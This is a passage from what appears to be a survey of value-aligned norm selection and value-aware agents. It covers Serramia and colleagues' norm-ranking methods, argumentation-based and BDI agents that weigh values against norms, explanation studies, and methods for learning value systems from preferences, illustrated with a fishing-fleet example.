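Suppose the fleet ranks protection of nature first, equality second and achievement third, and the policymaker has four candidate norms. Each norm fully promotes one value and does not affect the others.

| Candidate norm | Value it promotes | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No boat may fish at the good spot | Protection of nature | 3 |
| Boats must take turns at the spot | Equality | 2 |
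| The boat with the smallest monthly catch may have an extra day there | Equality | 2 |
| Boats may use their largest nets there | Achievement | 1 |

The ban conflicts with each of the other three norms, which are compatible with one another. If only values count, the policymaker chooses between the ban, with a utility of 3, and the other three together, with a utility of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Under the numerical method, the policymaker selects the three norms and so opens the spot to fishing, even with large nets, although the fleet puts nature first.

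With the original random ε, the answer can change from one run to the next. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the ban wins about one time in twelve. Without the extra-day norm, the ban would tie with an opposing total of 3 under the simplified rule, and would win half the time under the random version. The random numbers prevent ties, but they leave to chance a question that the policymaker never answered.

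In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) consider it a fault of the 2018 method that many norms serving minor values can outweigh one that serves the most important value. They also doubt that a policymaker can say whether a norm promotes safety to degree 0.6 or 0.7. In their new method, the policymaker states only whether a norm promotes a value, and the method converts the ranking of values into a ranking of whole normative systems in three steps.

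1. *Induction.* The ranking of values carries over to the groups of norms that promote them. In the fishery, the group containing only the ban ranks above the group with turns and the extra day, which ranks above the group with large nets.
2. *Grounding.* Each norm gets a profile that counts how often it appears in the first group, the second group and so on. The ban has the profile (1, 0, 0), turns and the extra day both have (0, 1, 0), and large nets have (0, 0, 1). The method compares profiles as one compares words in a dictionary, so the first difference decides. This procedure, called lex-cel, comes from social choice theory, where its inventors proved that it is the only one to satisfy a particular set of fairness conditions.
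3. *Lifting.* Each possible set of norms gets a similar profile, which counts how many norms it contains from each rank. The ban alone has (1, 0, 0) and the other three norms together have (0, 2, 1). The ban wins on the first number.

The two methods therefore choose different sets. They would have chosen the same set if the ban had competed only with taking turns, since 3 is more than 2.

Ranking every set explicitly is impractical for a long list of norms, because seven norms already allow 128 sets and each further norm doubles the number. Serramia and colleagues prove that a solver can find the same top-ranked set by maximising a sum of weights. A norm's weight is 1 plus the combined weight of all norms in lower ranks, so the weights only encode the ranking. Large nets have a weight of 1, turns and the extra day 2 each, and the ban 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is one more than the other three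 combined.

These weights grow very fast. If 500 norms were spread evenly over ten ranked values, each norm in the top rank would need a weight of about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is close to the limit of ordinary solvers, since they calculate with about 16 digits. Solving one rank at a time could avoid the problem, by including as many norms as possible from the top rank before moving down.

It is less clear that the qualitative answer is right. Serramia and colleagues say that the numerical method goes against the policymaker's preferences, but she has said only that nature matters more than equality. The dictionary order implies that one norm for nature outweighs any number of norms for equality, which she has not said. Schwartz describes people as trading values off against each other, and a fleet that puts nature first might still refuse to close its best spot for a small gain to the fish. The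 numerical method allows such trade-offs but uses an arbitrary formula to set how much each value counts against the others. A ranking alone is not enough to determine which method is right about the fishery.

In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prefer the qualitative approach. They call norms with small positive utilities "mediocre norms" and think that any method that adds up utilities risks choosing too many of them. However, the 2020 method cannot record that a norm demotes a value. If confiscating a boat helped the fish stock, the policymaker could mark it as promoting nature but could not mark its effect on the owner. In *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) solves this problem with labels for different degrees of promotion and demotion. Like the 2020 method, the new one compares these labels without converting them into utilities.

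### How long the choice takes

Selecting norms under these constraints is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Serramia and colleagues therefore timed a standard commercial solver on a desktop computer. They first generated 27,000 artificial problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms and no values. In the hardest settings, the solver took an average of 1.6, 7 and 280 seconds respectively. Problems became harder as the number of conflicts grew relative to the number of general norms. A general norm makes the search easier because selecting it rules out every norm beneath it.

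They then added values to the hardest kind of problem, which has no general norms. They used one value for every 33 norms, the ratio that had proved slowest. The table gives median times in seconds.

| | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 | 6.28 | 199.39 |
| Norms linked to values at random | 1.67 | 6.82 | 227.27 |
| 80% of norms support the most preferred values | 1.68 | 6.28 | 221.99 |
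| 20% of norms support the most preferred values | 1.67 | 6.37 | 190.91 |

Taking values into account adds at most 14% to the solver's median time. It can reduce the time when most norms support unpopular values, because the solver can discard those norms early. Unlike Montes and Sierra's search, the method needs no simulation, so a policymaker with thousands of proposals and no model of her society can use it.

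The solver's running time of a few minutes doesn't include the work of filling in the table, which has some 750,000 entries for 5,000 norms and about 150 values. In the tests, the computer generated the links between norms and values and set every support rate to 1. The results therefore show that the method is fast, but not that anyone could supply the input or would like the resulting norms.

### Where the numbers could come from

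Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, no longer ask the policymaker how far a norm promotes a value. They ask her to judge the action that the norm regulates, in the context where the norm applies. For each value she gives two numbers between −1 and +1. One says how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the other how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. The two may not have the same sign, since an action cannot be good both to do and to leave undone by the standard of a single value. The norm's promotion of the value then follows:

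- for an obligation, (score for performing − score for not performing) ÷ 2
- for a permission, the same number multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that the policymaker chooses
- for a prohibition, the same number with its sign reversed

Serramia and colleagues take the rule from moral philosophy, drawing on J. O. Urmson, Roderick Chisholm and Sven Ove Hansson, among others, for the idea that the moral standing of actions connects norms to values. On this account, an obligation serves a value if the action is good to perform and bad to omit. A permission only requires the action to be good to perform, and a prohibition requires it to be bad to perform and good to omit. Performing and omitting an action need separate scores because some actions are admirable without being anyone's duty.

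Their running example is a game in which agents walk from one point to another and find litter in the way. Civility ranks above timeliness, with weights of 2 and 1. For civility, cleaning up the litter scores 0.8, but leaving it scores 0 because it isn't the agent's litter. An obligation to clean it up therefore promotes civility by only 0.4. Cleaning takes time, so the obligation also demotes timeliness by 0.5, and its total is 0.4 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all litter in sight totals 0 and a permission to kick litter aside totals −1, so the program selects the first obligation.

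The same calculation covers the confiscated boat. If taking the boat scores −1 for security and leaving it scores 0, an obligation to hand it over demotes security by 0.5, even if a pension later fully compensates the owner. The policymaker doesn't have to anticipate this wrong, as the designer of a semantics function would, because the norm is already on her list. A large enough gain for nature would still outweigh the owner's loss, because the 2023 method adds up scores again, despite the researchers' own case against doing so. It also weights values more steeply than the 2018 method, by counting all lower ranks rather than just the next one, so the weights in the fishery become 4, 2 and 1. The ban still loses, by 4 to 5, if all four norms promote their values fully and permissions count as much as obligations.

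Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to real opinions from the 2017 European Values Study. They considered whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce. They weighted the value of religion by the share of respondents who considered religion important in their lives, and the value of permissiveness by the share who did not. To estimate how far each value supports or opposes adoption, they averaged answers to a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, using the religious respondents for religion and the less religious respondents for permissiveness. The program recommended permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

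The case study doesn't really test the method. Weighting each group's average answer by the group's share of respondents just gives the average answer of all respondents. In Sweden, for instance, 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 gives a score of 0.56 for permitting adoption, the same number one would get by averaging the answers to the survey question without considering values. The researchers also assumed that not performing an action always scores the exact opposite of performing it, so scoring the two separately made no difference.

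### Are the labels inert?

Montes objects that the 2018 and 2020 methods take the value support function as an input. The computer receives the statement that turn-taking promotes equality but does not use the states that turn-taking brings about. Montes says this makes values "inert labels" that an agent cannot reason about. She and her colleagues make the same objection to much of machine ethics, where programmers attach values to options or plans by hand. They want the agent itself to work out how well a norm aligns with values, either by formally analysing the behaviour the norm would induce or by simulation.

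Part of this objection no longer applies to the 2023 method. A computer can now derive the promotion scores of prohibitions and obligations from the same judgements, and it can explain a norm's score by pointing to those judgements. The judgements also give the value meaning, because each one concerns an action in a particular context. Designers have to write semantics functions by hand too, and may well find it easier to say that littering is uncivil than to write a formula that scores every state of a street for civility.

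In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues accept that the policymaker must know her field well enough to say which values each norm promotes. They also say their numerical method is not a strict form of consequentialism, because a norm's utility comes from its stated support for values, but in 2023 they called their approach "inherently utilitarian". Both descriptions fit because the method adds up scores, as a utilitarian would, but the scores don't measure consequences.

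The objection about consequences therefore still applies. The policymaker may judge that taking turns is fair, but if only the fast boats can reach the spot and return in a day, the owners' incomes will diverge. Her table will still list the norm as promoting equality. The 2023 rule uses only the type of norm and the judgement of the action, so an obligation to pay tax gets the same score whether the authorities catch half of all evaders or none. In the simulated tax society, the norms that were best for equality and those that were best for fairness imposed the same kinds of obligation but at different rates, which the rule does not take into account.

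A policymaker could partly answer the objection by simulating each candidate norm separately and entering its measured alignment in the table. The numerical methods would then go wrong only where norms depend on each other, but that is common. For example, the fine for breaking the fishing quota does nothing alone but makes the quota far more effective. The table would list a small benefit for the quota and 0 for the fine. If only values and costs count, the program would select the quota without the fine, because enforcement costs money.

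## The view that values belong in each agent's own decisions

If a fleet adopts a quota without a fine, it depends on each boat's agent to comply. Choosing the quota for its good effects, or for the values a policymaker lists beside it, does not give the agents a reason to do so. Some researchers therefore put values into the agents, as reasons to follow, bend or break a norm. The field tends to study decisions and norms separately. Osman (2025) observes in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* that work on aligning single agents deals with how they make decisions, while work on groups of agents deals with their norms.

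Many agents that reason about norms have no values. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), agents built on the NoA architecture always comply, because they have no goals or values that could conflict with a norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys other designs, in which an agent weighs the likely punishment against the goals that a norm would hinder. Such an agent will break any inconvenient norm if the likely punishment is light enough. An agent with values could follow a norm that nobody enforces, or break one and accept the punishment.

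### Arguments from values

In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, follow the philosopher R. M. Hare in treating moral reasoning as working out what one ought to do in a particular situation, not as applying norms. Norms may emerge from this reasoning. Hare thought that sensible people think hard about a difficult case once, then store the answer as a rule so they don't have to think as hard the next time.

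In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney choose a BDI agent's course of action using an argumentation scheme, a fixed pattern of argument. The pattern is that in the present circumstances I should perform this action, because it will lead to new circumstances that achieve a goal and so promote a value. An opponent can challenge every part of this. The circumstances may be different, the action may not have the predicted effect, the effect may not promote the value, or the action may demote another value. A later version, in *States, goals and values*, represents goals separately, so it can record when two agents disagree about what counts as fulfilling a goal or promoting a value.

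The arguments come from a model of states and transitions. Each transition is a joint action, the combination of what all the agents do at that moment, because one agent's choice rarely determines the outcome alone. For each value, the designer marks the transition + if it promotes the value, − if it demotes it and = if it does neither.

Arguments for incompatible actions attack each other. An attack succeeds only if the agent ranks the value behind the attacking argument at least as high as the value behind the argument it attacks. Two agents that rank values differently can therefore accept different arguments without either making a mistake.

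The scheme can justify breaking a norm as well as keeping it. British drivers must keep to the left. This rule serves both safety and progress, and those values help a driver decide when and how to break it. When a parked car blocks the lane and nothing is coming the other way, keeping left stops progress, and moving to the right endangers nobody. Mounting the pavement would also get the driver past, but she might hit a pedestrian. If another car is approaching, most drivers will rank safety above progress and wait.

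### A rescue in closed waters

Suppose the fleet has closed the ground where its fish spawn and forbids every boat to enter. One night a boat's engine fails inside the closed area, and the boat drifts towards the rocks. The owner of the nearest boat ranks benevolence first, protection of nature second and wealth third, so acting on his highest value would mean entering the area to help, which the norm forbids. His agent reasons in three stages.

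To formulate the problem, the agent lists its options and their effects on the three values. Towing a net slows the boat so much that it would arrive too late to help.

| Option | Benevolence | Protection of nature | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out and radio the coastguard | − | = | = |
| Enter with nets stowed | + | − | − |
| Enter with nets down | − | − | + |

The agent then decides what it believes about the situation and about what others will do. Here it believes that the drifting boat will hit the rocks in an hour, that the coastguard needs three hours to arrive, and that no other boat is close enough to help.

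*Choosing an option.* The table yields four arguments, each resting on one value:

- Rescue: enter with nets stowed, because this saves the crew (benevolence).
- Spawning: stay out, because any boat disturbs the fish (protection of nature).
- Fine: do not enter with nets stowed, because the owner will have to pay for it (wealth).
- Catch: enter with nets down, because the fish will more than cover the fine (wealth).

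Spawning, Fine and Catch all attack Rescue, but the attacks fail because benevolence, the value behind Rescue, ranks above their values. Rescue defeats Spawning and Catch, so the agent enters with its nets stowed and the owner pays the fine.

The result depends on the facts as well as the ranking. If a lifeboat were ten minutes away, the crew would be safe without the agent's help, so the argument for rescue would no longer hold and the agent would stay out.

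If protection of nature ranks first, Spawning defeats Rescue and the agent stays out while the boat drifts onto the rocks. If wealth ranks first, Catch defeats both Rescue and Spawning, so the agent trawls through the spawning ground and does not rescue the crew. The same procedure justifies all three actions, so a designer who wants decent behaviour must also supply a decent ranking. Defenders of the approach suggest deriving one from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which were written to teach people which values to put first.

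The plus signs in the table also do not show how much good an action does. If the other skipper only wanted a tow to save fuel, helping him would still promote benevolence, so the owner's ranking would justify entering the spawning ground to do it. Researchers have proposed recording how much an action promotes each value, but they have not agreed on a method.

### Targets and current levels

Under a fixed ranking, the top value also decides every choice it bears on, however well the agent has served it lately. In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) make a value's importance depend on how poorly the agent has served it lately. In their example, a man who is trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday, but he can still walk to the shop to buy it, because health bears on how he travels as well as what he eats.

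Each value v has a target, T(v), and a current level, S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes the value. The designer notes on each plan how much it would raise or lower each level. She also gives each value a salience, which expresses how much it matters for the goal at hand, and she should not make values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle important at the same time. A constraint solver, a program that searches for the best option satisfying a set of conditions, then picks the course of action that minimises

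sum over all values of salience × (max(T(v) − S(v), 0))²

where S(v) is the level after the plan. A value at or above its target adds nothing to the sum. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones, so the agent attends first to the values it has neglected most.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that orders meals for an elderly person. The four values are the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability. All have equal salience and a target of 100, and their current levels are 110, 50, 80 and 20. The table shows how each meal changes these levels and the sum the formula gives. The figures for the local pizza are averages, because the robot walks to collect it in good weather and drives in bad weather.

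| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local company | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a cheaper multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |

The frozen meal has the lowest sum, yet Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose the local pizza. No change in salience could explain this, because the frozen meal is better for every value except desire, which is already above its target and so doesn't count. The program must therefore have used a different formula or different numbers from those in the paper. The solver found its answer in about a quarter of a second, which is fast enough for a household robot, at least on a problem of this size.

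The design has no explicit norms. If a doctor forbade the user to eat pizza, the designer could record the ban only as a further loss of health or some other value. The agent would then treat breaking the doctor's rule like any other loss.

### Willingness to comply

Another design adds values to a BDI agent that already represents norms. The designer specifies how far each outcome promotes or demotes the user's values, which are drawn from Schwartz's ten. The agent's willingness to comply with a norm then depends partly on how well the norm agrees with those values. Two agents may face the same fine for taking their boats into the spawning ground, but the one whose owner cares about nature will be more willing to stay out.

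It is hard to express values in numbers without distorting them. Jazon Szabo, who works on such agents, describes this difficulty in *Paper by Jazon Szabo on integrating quantitative and qualitative reasoning*, a notice from Safe and Trusted AI, a British doctoral training centre. Values can be vague and approximate, as people are, but they can also require complex calculations, which machines do well. Szabo and his co-authors try to combine qualitative and quantitative reasoning in one formalism.

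In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues write the decision whether to comply with a norm into the agent's code. Their agent has to get to work and can walk, drive, share a ride or take the train. A norm obliges train passengers to have a ticket or pay a fine. The programmer turns the norm into a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, ride without one, or do nothing because the norm does not apply. The programmer then links this goal to the point in the train plan where the agent can still buy a ticket.

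The ticket costs 1, and the agent puts the expected cost of riding without one at 1.5, based on the fine and the chance of getting caught. Because fares support a public good, the agent multiplies the ticket price by a weight that reflects its values. With a weight of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5 and the agent buys it, but with a weight of 2 it counts as 2 and the agent knowingly breaks the norm. The norm can also change the choice of transport. If driving costs less than both the ticket and the expected fine, the agent takes the car.

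However, an agent that doesn't care about the public good would have a weight of 1, and it would also buy the ticket, because 1 is less than 1.5. The agent cheats only if its weight is above 1.5, which means it dislikes public transport fares more than other expenses. Values make a more natural difference when enforcement is weak. If the expected fine were 0.8, the indifferent agent would cheat and the public-spirited one, with its weight of 0.5, would still pay. Winikoff and colleagues also list loss of reputation as a consequence of cheating, but the preference rules they print compare only speed and cost.

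They compare the new approach with seven earlier ones and find that only the new one lets an agent add a step to its plan, such as buying a ticket, to comply with a norm. It also runs on existing agent platforms without modifying them. It has trouble with norms that forbid a state, such as being on the train without a ticket, instead of an action. The agent would have to look ahead to see which plans lead to that state, and ordinary BDI platforms cannot do this. The programmer can often avoid this problem by forbidding the action that leads to the state, in this case boarding without a ticket.

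### Explaining the choice to people

An agent that acts on reasons can also report them. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues generate such reports from an agent's beliefs, desires and valuings. Valuings, a term from the psychologist Bertram Malle, are positive or negative attitudes towards an action or its outcome. They are more concrete than values, so "This coffee is cheap" can express a valuing, whereas wealth is a value.

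In their example, Jo is visiting another university and wants coffee. The kitchen has bad coffee that is free to anyone with a staff card, his colleague Ann has good free coffee in her office, and a shop some way off sells very good coffee. If the agent in Jo's position goes to the shop, the program explains the choice by giving the condition that made it possible (he had money), the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was not in her office), and his preference among those that remained (he likes the shop's coffee better than the kitchen's). It can add the goal he was pursuing, any earlier attempt that failed, and links between steps, such as going to the kitchen in order to get coffee there.

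Winikoff and colleagues tested the explanations on 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read about one of an agent's three possible coffee choices and ranked five explanations for it. Participants preferred explanations that combined valuings with beliefs, or that made a concrete comparison, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". They ranked explanations without valuings lower. They also ranked the vague "This is the best possible coffee available" lower, except when the agent had gone to the shop, where the statement was true.

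The second study, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), used a fictional phone assistant called SAM. SAM buys a bus ticket for a user who normally walks or cycles home, and the surprised user asks for an explanation. Participants again ranked five explanations. The odds that they preferred an explanation rose by 1,002%, to about eleven times as high, when it included valuings. The odds rose by 127% with beliefs and 72% with desires, but fell by 69% with links. Winikoff and Sidorenko do not recommend dropping links, because only one explanation contained them and it was also the longest.

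Among 74 respondents, trust in SAM correlated moderately (0.46) with trust in technology generally. Winikoff and Sidorenko find this encouraging because it leaves room for explanations to affect trust. But every participant saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether they increased trust.

The valuings in both studies concern everyday matters such as price, quality and travel time. People liked hearing that the bus was the fastest option and that SAM believed speed mattered most to them. Neither study tested explanations that appealed to an abstract value such as benevolence, or explanations for breaking a norm. Osman considers value-based explanation underdeveloped. Someone whose agent has incurred a fine may want a different sort of explanation from someone asking about a cup of coffee.

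### Can a platform rely on its agents' values?

The fleet cannot check that any of its agents has good values, which is one of Montes and Sierra's reasons for working on norms instead. An agent that joins the fishery tomorrow may rank wealth first or have no values at all. Value-based argumentation would not stop it from trawling past the drifting boat, because the method works equally well with any ranking of values. The fleet can, however, publish a norm, track the boats' positions and fine those that break it, without knowing what goes on inside an agent.

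The strongest case against relying on agents' values starts from the premise that in an open system, which agents from any source can join, nobody can assume that they all follow the same ethical code. Bench-Capon accepts this premise in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, but adds that the designer of such a system cannot simply impose norms either.

Those who want agents to reason about values reply that rules without reasons fail in cases nobody foresaw. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose the park's managers enforce it with bollards. If a visitor has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, and the visitor may die because of a rule meant to keep visitors safe. Software that rejects every command to enter the spawning ground would likewise block a rescue of the drifting crew. The fleet could add an exception for rescues,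 but it would also need exceptions for a boat sheltering from a storm and a boat trying to contain a fuel leak, and nobody can list every exception in advance.

However, agents with values also depend on what their designers foresaw. Every mechanism needs someone to write a good deal by hand:

| Mechanism | What people must supply |
|---|---|
| Value-based argumentation | The possible states and joint actions, a mark for each transition and value, and a ranking of the values |
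| Value-based plan selection | The effects of plans on each value, the values' targets, starting levels and rate of decline, their salience for each goal, and the probability of outside events such as rain |
| Willingness to comply | How far each outcome promotes or demotes each value, and the user's values |
| Norm-aware plans | The point in a plan where each norm applies, the costs of complying and violating, and the agent's preferences |
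| Explanation by valuings | A tree of goals and actions with their conditions, the relevant qualities of each option, and preferences among them |

An agent can't take a fuel leak into account if its model has no state for one. Values help with unforeseen cases only if the designer has attached them to general features that new cases share with old ones. For example, a rule that leaving a crew in danger demotes benevolence covers engine failure, fire and storms, and it applies to every norm that might stand in the way of a rescue. Writing this rule is much less work than writing exceptions for each norm, but the agent still has to recognise that a crew is in danger and decide in time. According to *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022), the BDI architecture does not guarantee how long an agent will deliberate.

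The fleet can still rely on shared norms and let agents break them when they have a reason, provided it enforces the norms with fines rather than making violations impossible. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) argue that members of a system may deviate from a norm if they can justify it. The paper also treats violations as feedback. A single violation may be noise, but a pattern suggests that the norm no longer fits the members' values, which can happen as members join and leave.

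*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* lists as an open question whether an explanation can excuse a violation. An agent that entered the spawning ground to fish could claim it was trying to help, and the fleet has no way to inspect its motives. But the fleet can check whether a boat was adrift, how far away the coastguard was and whether the nets were stowed. It could waive the fine on that evidence without relying on the agent's account of its values.

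## The view that values should be learned rather than written by hand

An agent that weighs a rescue against a closed spawning ground relies on plus and minus signs entered by a person. People also write Montes and Sierra's semantics functions and fill in Serramia and colleagues' tables. Some researchers would rather have a program infer people's values from their choices, or from how they compare concrete options.

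One reason to learn values is that specifying them by hand takes a lot of work. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, point out that existing methods for combining a group's values need every member to rate how well each possible decision agrees with each value. Five boat owners judging four rules by Schwartz's ten values would have to supply 200 numbers, and 50 more for every new rule.

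People may also write down the wrong thing. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider Schwartz's theory a good starting point but find his values too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but brings jobs, so one person defends it as good for the community and another opposes it as bad for the community. Anyone who writes a formula for that value has to settle the dispute in advance, and the formula may be out of date a few years later. Comparing two situations is easier than defining a value. An owner who can't express equality as a formula may still be sure that the boats shared the good spot more equally in May than in June.

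### Meanings and weights

*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into two tasks. The program learns a grounding for each value, which all the agents in a setting share, and the weight each agent gives to each value. In the paper's example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway. The routes' scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

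| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total for a driver who weights efficiency double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver cares more about efficiency, but she takes the highway because it saves a lot of fuel and adds only a little time. She would have driven through the city under Serramia and colleagues' dictionary order.

The program starts without any of these numbers. To learn what sustainability means, it needs pairs of routes and a judgement about which of the two is more sustainable. A neural network gives each route a score A, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

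probability that route e beats route e′ = exp A(e) ÷ [exp A(e) + exp A(e′)]

With the scores above, the highway beats the city route on sustainability with a probability of 0.69. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match people's judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons rather than only watching people, because watching a driver who always takes the best of three routes doesn't show how she would rank the other two. They also want to know how much better one route is than another, since the weights will multiply that difference.

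The program can learn the weights from the driver's behaviour. It starts with a set of weights, computes which roads a driver with those weights would use, compares them with the roads she actually uses, and corrects the weights. This technique, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers goals from behaviour.

A program that fixes the meanings of values before learning their weights may find no weights that match a person's preferences. Suppose the first-come rule scores 1 for achievement and 0 for equality, turn-taking scores 0 and 1, and a mixture of the two rules scores somewhere in between on both values. One owner prefers the first-come rule, then turn-taking, then the mixture. If the program gives the mixture 0.3 on each value, weights of 0.6 for achievement and 0.4 for equality reproduce the owner's order, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If it gives the mixture 0.3 for achievement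 and 0.7 for equality, which are also in-between scores, no weights reproduce that order. In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue for learning meanings and weights together, with priority for the meanings.

### What Swiss train passengers value

Their 2025 method also sorts people into groups with similar value systems. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce her choices, adjusts the weights and meanings to fit the new groups, and repeats. Occasional random changes keep it from settling too early on a poor solution. Three measures guide the search:

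- *Coherence* is the share of people's comparisons on a single value that the learned meaning reproduces.
- *Representativeness* is the share of a person's overall choices that her group's value system reproduces, averaged over everyone.
- *Conciseness* is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would disagree.

Among the most coherent meanings, the program looks for the groups with the highest value of

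conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness)

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied this to a survey in which 388 people in Switzerland each chose nine times between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The three values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system for everybody reproduced 80.7% of the choices, compared with 75.0% when the program learned the meanings first and the weights afterwards. Two groups scored best on the formula but reproduced only 81.5% of the choices, so the researchers chose three, which reproduced 84.5%.

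| Main value of the group | Average size | Weights for time, cost and comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time efficiency | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost efficiency | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, yet the groups differ in trip purpose in plausible ways. Business travellers make up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers make up 16% of the cost group but 8% of the sample.

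Perfect coherence doesn't show that the program can learn what people mean by a value, because no traveller said which route was more comfortable. The researchers generated those comparisons from their own rule that a route is more comfortable if it has both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains, so the network recovered a definition they had written by hand. In 28% of cases the rule didn't determine which route was more comfortable, which left the network's comfort scores unconstrained. The researchers suspect that this is why the single value system put nearly all its weight on comfort. Since the comfort network also received prices and travel times, the weight of 0.92 for "comfort" may partly reflect both.

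They also trained an ordinary reward model, which learns to predict choices without reference to values. It reproduced 96.4% of the choices, although some of that accuracy may come from memorising particular trips. Its coherence was about 0.5 or lower on every value, so nobody could identify a concern for time or money in it. On these data, a designer who wants to know which values an agent serves has to accept a fit about 12 percentage points lower.

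### Firefighters and cars

In a simulation, researchers can compare the learned weights with the true ones. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this in 2026 with simulated firefighters who weigh professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the program learned 0.201 and 0.800.

The program did less well with simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, but the program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The wrong weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel. But if the city opened a fast road that took a lot of fuel to drive, an agent using those weights might avoid it for the sake of sustainability, which the driver doesn't value.

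In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the grouping method to sequences of actions. The program first guesses the meanings, groups and weights from a fixed set of comparisons. It then tries out behaviour that suits each group, asks some of the agents to compare the results by each value and overall, and revises its guess. The table shows the percentage of new comparisons that three methods got right: this one, one that uses only the fixed comparisons, and PbMORL, an earlier method that also asks questions as it learns. In the second environment, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) or driving over bumps (comfort).

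| | Fixed comparisons | PbMORL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preferences | 91.5 | 92.2 | 96.8 |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 86.0 | 86.3 | 96.7 |
| Firefighters: proximity | 85.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| Car: overall preferences | 77.1 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Car: achievement | 77.5 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Car: safety | 68.2 | 75.0 | 88.3 |
| Car: comfort | 62.8 | 64.9 | 74.8 |

The new method is also less demanding than PbMORL, because each agent gives preferences based only on its own value system. PbMORL can require preferences under any combination of weights, including ones that nobody holds.

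With fixed comparisons, the program got 91.5% of the firefighters' overall preferences right and still behaved badly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured the largest loss for any simulated value system when the learned behaviour replaced the best possible behaviour. It was 46.7 with fixed comparisons and 0.2 with the new method. An agent that acts on what it has learned can end up in situations that the comparisons did not cover, where its scores may be badly wrong.

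All the answers came from simulated agents, 15 in the first environment and 28 in the second, with one true meaning for each value. Real firefighters may disagree about what professionalism requires. The researchers assume that people mostly agree on what values mean, but accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society. They also want to ask fewer questions, since real people would tire of answering them.

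### Steering a language model with Schwartz's values

Agents that run on language models take values and norms as text. A designer can tell such an agent to care about benevolence without grounding the word, because the model has already learned how people use it. Tzeng and Dignum call an approach implicit if it relies on patterns in data, as this one does, and explicit if someone translates values into formulas or logic.

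*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by using Schwartz's ten values as coordinates. Its system changes the values an answer expresses while keeping the content. For example, it could make an answer more conservation-oriented, in Schwartz's sense of security, conformity and tradition.

1. A detector scores the original answer on each of the ten values.
2. A translator turns the user's request into a change in those scores, and the system adds the change to the original scores to get a target.
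3. A rewriter, which is a small language model, writes a new answer to fit the target.

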